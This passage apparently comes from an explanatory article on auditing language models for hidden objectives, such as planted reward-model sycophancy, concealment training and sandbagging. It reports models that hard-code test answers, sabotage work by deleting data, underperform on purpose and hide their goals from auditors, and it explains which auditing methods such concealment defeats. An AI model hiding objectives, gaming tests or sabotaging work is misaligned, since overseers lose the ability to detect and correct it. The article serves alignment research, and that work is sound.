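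The organisers had to check that the model had learned an objective and not just a collection of habits. A model with a separate habit for each rewarded bias would put chocolate in the same recipes as a model that tries to please reward models in general. The organisers therefore left some biases out of the second stage, so that the model had read about them but had never been rewarded for acting on them. In the replica, the second stage included 46 biases and left out five. Training on the 46 also made the model exploit the other five more often, which separate habits wouldn't explain. One version of the model failed this check. It had read the same documents but had only imitated high-scoring responses, and it did not carry the behaviour over to the five.

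Another pair of candidate computations remains possible after this check. Trenton Bricken, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic who took part in the audit, described the model to Patel in the 2025 podcast *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* In his account, the documents said that AI models always do these things, and the model did them because it took itself to be an AI model. If someone gave it a made-up report that AI systems love giving financial advice, it might add financial advice to an answer about volcanoes.

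"Please the reward model" and "do what AI models are said to do" predict the same behaviour on all 52 biases and on the five in the check. They would predict different behaviour if a document said that AI models often do something that reward models penalise. Bricken's example mentions no reward, so it slightly favours the second description, but it is an anecdote, and the model may have treated a reward as implied. Even people who write all the training data can be unsure which of two goals they have trained into a model, much as the CoinRun agent's training was consistent with more than one goal.

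### Four teams

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages through a programming interface. VentureBeat reports that the first three found the objective and the fourth failed despite extensive efforts. Bricken told Patel that the teams had three days and that one of the two interpretability teams found the objective in 90 minutes.

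The exercise shows that auditors can find a concealed objective if they have enough access. It doesn't show which kind of access mattered, because the successful teams had both weights and data, and the one team without them could have failed for other reasons. The same people can't repeat the exercise, since they now know the answer.

### Getting the model to give itself away

Direct questions were the least promising approach, because the concealment training had prepared the model for them. Unusual formats worked better. A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers that show whose turn it is. An auditor can end the text with the marker that opens the user's turn and let the model write the user's next message. Marks and colleagues had trained the model to conceal its objective only when writing as the assistant, and the user messages it wrote sometimes revealed the objective.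 Auditors can also write a third-person description of an assistant that behaves oddly and let the model complete the explanation.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that 1.2 percent of samples from the original model revealed information about the biases with the first method, and 11.4 percent with the second. At those rates, an auditor would have about a 70 percent chance of seeing at least one such sample in 100 with the first method, and a 91 percent chance in 20 with the second. Neither method worked on the replica after its concealment training. An auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't know in advance which formats its training had covered.

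A model can confess its objective outright, and no other kind of evidence is as explicit. But a model that has read about the biases can describe them without acting on them, so the auditor still has to test its behavior, for example by asking for recipes and checking whether they include chocolate.

### Searching the training data

*Semantic search* finds passages by meaning, even when the wording differs. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, names semantic search and interpretability tools as the keys to winning this game. The training documents described the biases explicitly, so an auditor could find them by searching for the right topic. An odd response from the model could suggest which topic to search for.

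The training data show only what the model might have learned. The version of the replica that only imitated good responses was trained on the same documents but did not acquire the general objective. Searching the data would also help less with an objective that nobody planted, because a goal that a model picks up from the pattern of rewarded responses may not be described in any document.

### Features as evidence

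A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features, as a crosscoder does, but at only one point in the model. If x is the list of activations there, it finds

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where b is a fixed list of numbers, each d is the pattern belonging to one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. For example, the activations (3, 1) could be 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1). There are usually many more features than activations, so many combinations would fit. Training therefore minimises

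(reconstruction error) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …),

where a larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features at a time.

Bricken looked at the features most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. One of them concerned biases in reward models, and it was active even when the conversation was about something else. An auditor who saw it would know what to ask about and what to search for in the data. But Marks and colleagues had trained their autoencoder partly on the synthetic documents, which gave it an opportunity to learn a feature for this topic.

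Sheshadri and colleagues tried an autoencoder that had never seen the documents. Among the 20 features most active on the assistant's marker, they found one that was active wherever the replica exploited a bias, whether by adding a country's population in parentheses, recommending a film or encouraging people to vote. It was also active on the training documents. This suggests that the biases share a mechanism, which is further evidence that they are not a set of separate habits.

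In the original Llama model, however, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. An auditor who labelled the feature from those texts might well have ignored it. The researchers recognised its importance because they already knew the objective, and they aren't sure the feature would have helped an auditing team.

Examiners also need to compare the finished model with the model before training. Otherwise they could mistake an ordinary feature of evasive prose for evidence that the model is hiding something. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small follow-up posted on the forum LessWrong, found that training had produced some of the replica's features associated with concealment, while others reflected patterns of language that the base model already had.

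So far these features have only been correlated with the behaviour. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger test. The researchers planted three objectives in a Mistral model and in a Qwen model: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's epicycles and inserting advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They used features shared by a panel of reference models to account for as much of each model's activity as they could, then trained sparse autoencoders on the remainder.

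The resulting features were on average 5 to 22 times as active on texts where the objective showed as on control texts. Suppressing them reduced the planted behaviour from 100 percent of responses to none and did not produce it on the controls. Suppressing them only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength, so the features seem to matter while the model is writing.

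This is good evidence that the features help produce the behaviour, but weaker evidence that an auditor would find them, because the researchers trained each autoencoder on transcripts in which the objective was already visible. It also doesn't show what the model would do in unfamiliar situations. Suppressing the same feature might stop the behaviour both in a model with a narrow habit of mentioning a dessert and in a model that plans ways to sell it.

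### Automated auditors

An AI auditor can start fresh each time, so researchers can repeat the same game and measure its success rate. Anthropic built an investigator from a language model that could chat with the target, search its data and read its features. In one run, the investigator suspected from the features that the target recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by talking to it.

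The investigator won Marks and colleagues' game in 13 percent of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to stick to its first ideas. When another program pooled the findings of many investigators, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Anthropic warns that these figures may be unrepresentative because it had also used this game to develop the investigator.

A single planted objective can't show how detection depends on the objective or on how it was planted. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models that covered 14 behaviours between them, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it. They also used two kinds of concealment training. The milder kind trained the model to imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour,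 and the stronger kind also penalised answers that did.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which made 16 attempts on each target with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tools | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
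| Chat, plus many prompts with the opening of the reply supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the user's next turn | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many completions of raw text | 58.0% |

For the last three sets of tools, a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, these tools were no better than chat. Steering towards honesty means adding to the target's activations a pattern that researchers derived from honest and dishonest responses. This steering hurt the audits because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed the false leads.

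How the behaviour was planted affected auditors' success as much as their choice of tools did. Their success rate, averaged over all the tools, was 51.3 percent on models trained with documents and the milder concealment, but 22.2 percent on those trained with example conversations and the stronger concealment. Having the model complete raw text worked especially well on models trained with documents, perhaps because it resembles how they learned the behaviour.

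Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, and lowered it by about four points on models with the stronger concealment. They still helped in some cases. The auditor discovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoder features, which pointed it towards AI governance. But supplying the openings of the model's replies led to success in 15 of 16.

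This seems to conflict with the original audit, in which the only team that failed was the one without internal access. But the two exercises differ in several ways. The three successful teams had up to three days and could search the training data. AuditBench also counts unusual formats, such as writing the user's turn, as black-box tools, though an ordinary programming interface may not allow them.

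Auditors also failed when they had the right evidence. One target passed impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers directly into its code. Its features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. *AuditBench* reports that choosing a hypothesis from the very large number of possibilities is difficult, while checking one is comparatively easy.

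### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would accuse a model that has none. Other exercises include benign models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. Three of their five models sabotaged Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but had not been trained to hide this from auditors. The other two were benign.

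An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor then had two hours to judge the five models. The auditor classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97 percent and each benign model a probability below 50 percent. In its reports and scores, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always described the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost this information when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other odd behaviour.

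With only five models, the error rates are very uncertain. If auditors wrongly accused half of all benign models, they would still clear both models in a benign sample of two a quarter of the time.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* had a much worse result. *Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example in a test for dangerous skills. In the first phase, a team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, prompting the models and applying *probes*, simple classifiers meant to detect deception from activations. Even with this access to activations, the team gave all three benign models a probability above 90 percent of sandbagging. It gave one real sandbagger 25 percent and called it "the only model that should be deployed".

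### What a clean audit shows

Marks told VentureBeat that a developer might one day give a model to auditors with a proven record of finding hidden goals, and that their failure to find one would provide some assurance. How much depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden objective. Let d be the detection rate, the probability that the audit finds an objective that is there, and let f be the false-alarm rate. After a clean audit, the probability of a hidden objective is

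p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose p is 10 percent and f is 10 percent.

| Detection rate | Probability of a hidden objective after a clean audit | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 36% |
| 20% | 9.0% | 18% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 10% |

If an audit with a detection rate of 80 percent raises no alarm, the probability that the model has a hidden objective falls to about a quarter of what it was. With a detection rate of 20 percent, close to AuditBench's average for its hardest models, the probability changes very little. If the detection rate is no higher than the false-alarm rate, the absence of an alarm gives no reassurance. An alarm is far from proof of a hidden objective, even in the best of these audits, because under these assumptions most models have none, and some of those will set off false alarms.

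Running more audits doesn't always help. If each audit had an independent 50 percent chance of finding a hidden objective, five audits that found nothing would be strong evidence that the model doesn't have one. But if all five use the same formats and the model's training happened to cover those formats, they may all fail for the same reason. Human experts, feature analysis and a data search are more informative together if they tend to miss different things.

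### From planted objectives to ordinary models

These detection rates come from planted objectives. The rates for objectives that arise in ordinary training could be higher, but there are good reasons to expect them to be lower. Planted behaviours usually come from a short burst of extra training on one subject. *AuditBench* cites work by Julian Minder and colleagues showing that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A goal that formed gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out. The organisers of an audit also choose objectives they can describe in a sentence, so that they can tell when someone has found the right answer, and aims that arise in ordinary training may be harder to state.

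Planted objectives can also be harder to find than real faults. Marks and colleagues trained their model to resist questioning, which many real faults don't involve. In AuditBench, chat alone was enough to identify flattery reliably, because the models flattered people in ordinary conversations. Ordinary users might notice such a fault before an auditor did.

Saboteurs are also harder to find when benign models behave strangely. According to Treutlein and colleagues, their saboteurs would have been trivial to find if the benign models had been as well behaved as Anthropic's released ones. Evaluation awareness could make saboteurs harder to catch. One saboteur's written reasoning included speculation that a request might be a test, but the researchers did not build saboteurs that detect an audit and behave well during it, leaving that to future work.

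Auditing agents find problems in models that nobody has tampered with. Anthropic's *Petri*, an open-source agent that stages conversations with a target model, used 111 starting instructions to elicit deception and attempts to undermine oversight from 14 frontier models. These results show that the behaviour occurs in the staged situations, but they don't provide a detection rate, because nobody has a complete list of the models' problems.

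Anthropic already uses audits in deciding what to say about the models it releases. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, it audited the model for hidden goals, among other things. Anthropic reports that an agent that works through conversation supplied findings for the Claude 4 system card. The investigator that can read features also found notable behaviour in real models. In the bottled-water case, its internal evidence suggested what to test, and conversation confirmed the behaviour. That seems the right division of labour at present, because features have often had misleading labels or pointed to a subject without identifying the behaviour.

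Anthropic has also cited its audits of several Claude models as evidence that the models are unlikely to sabotage the company. Treutlein and colleagues' experiment supports using audits this way for sabotage that a model makes no effort to hide. They say that subtle underperformance would be much harder to detect, because each bad result could look like an honest mistake. An auditor might have to compare average performance over many tasks, and their automated agents have not yet made such comparisons effectively.
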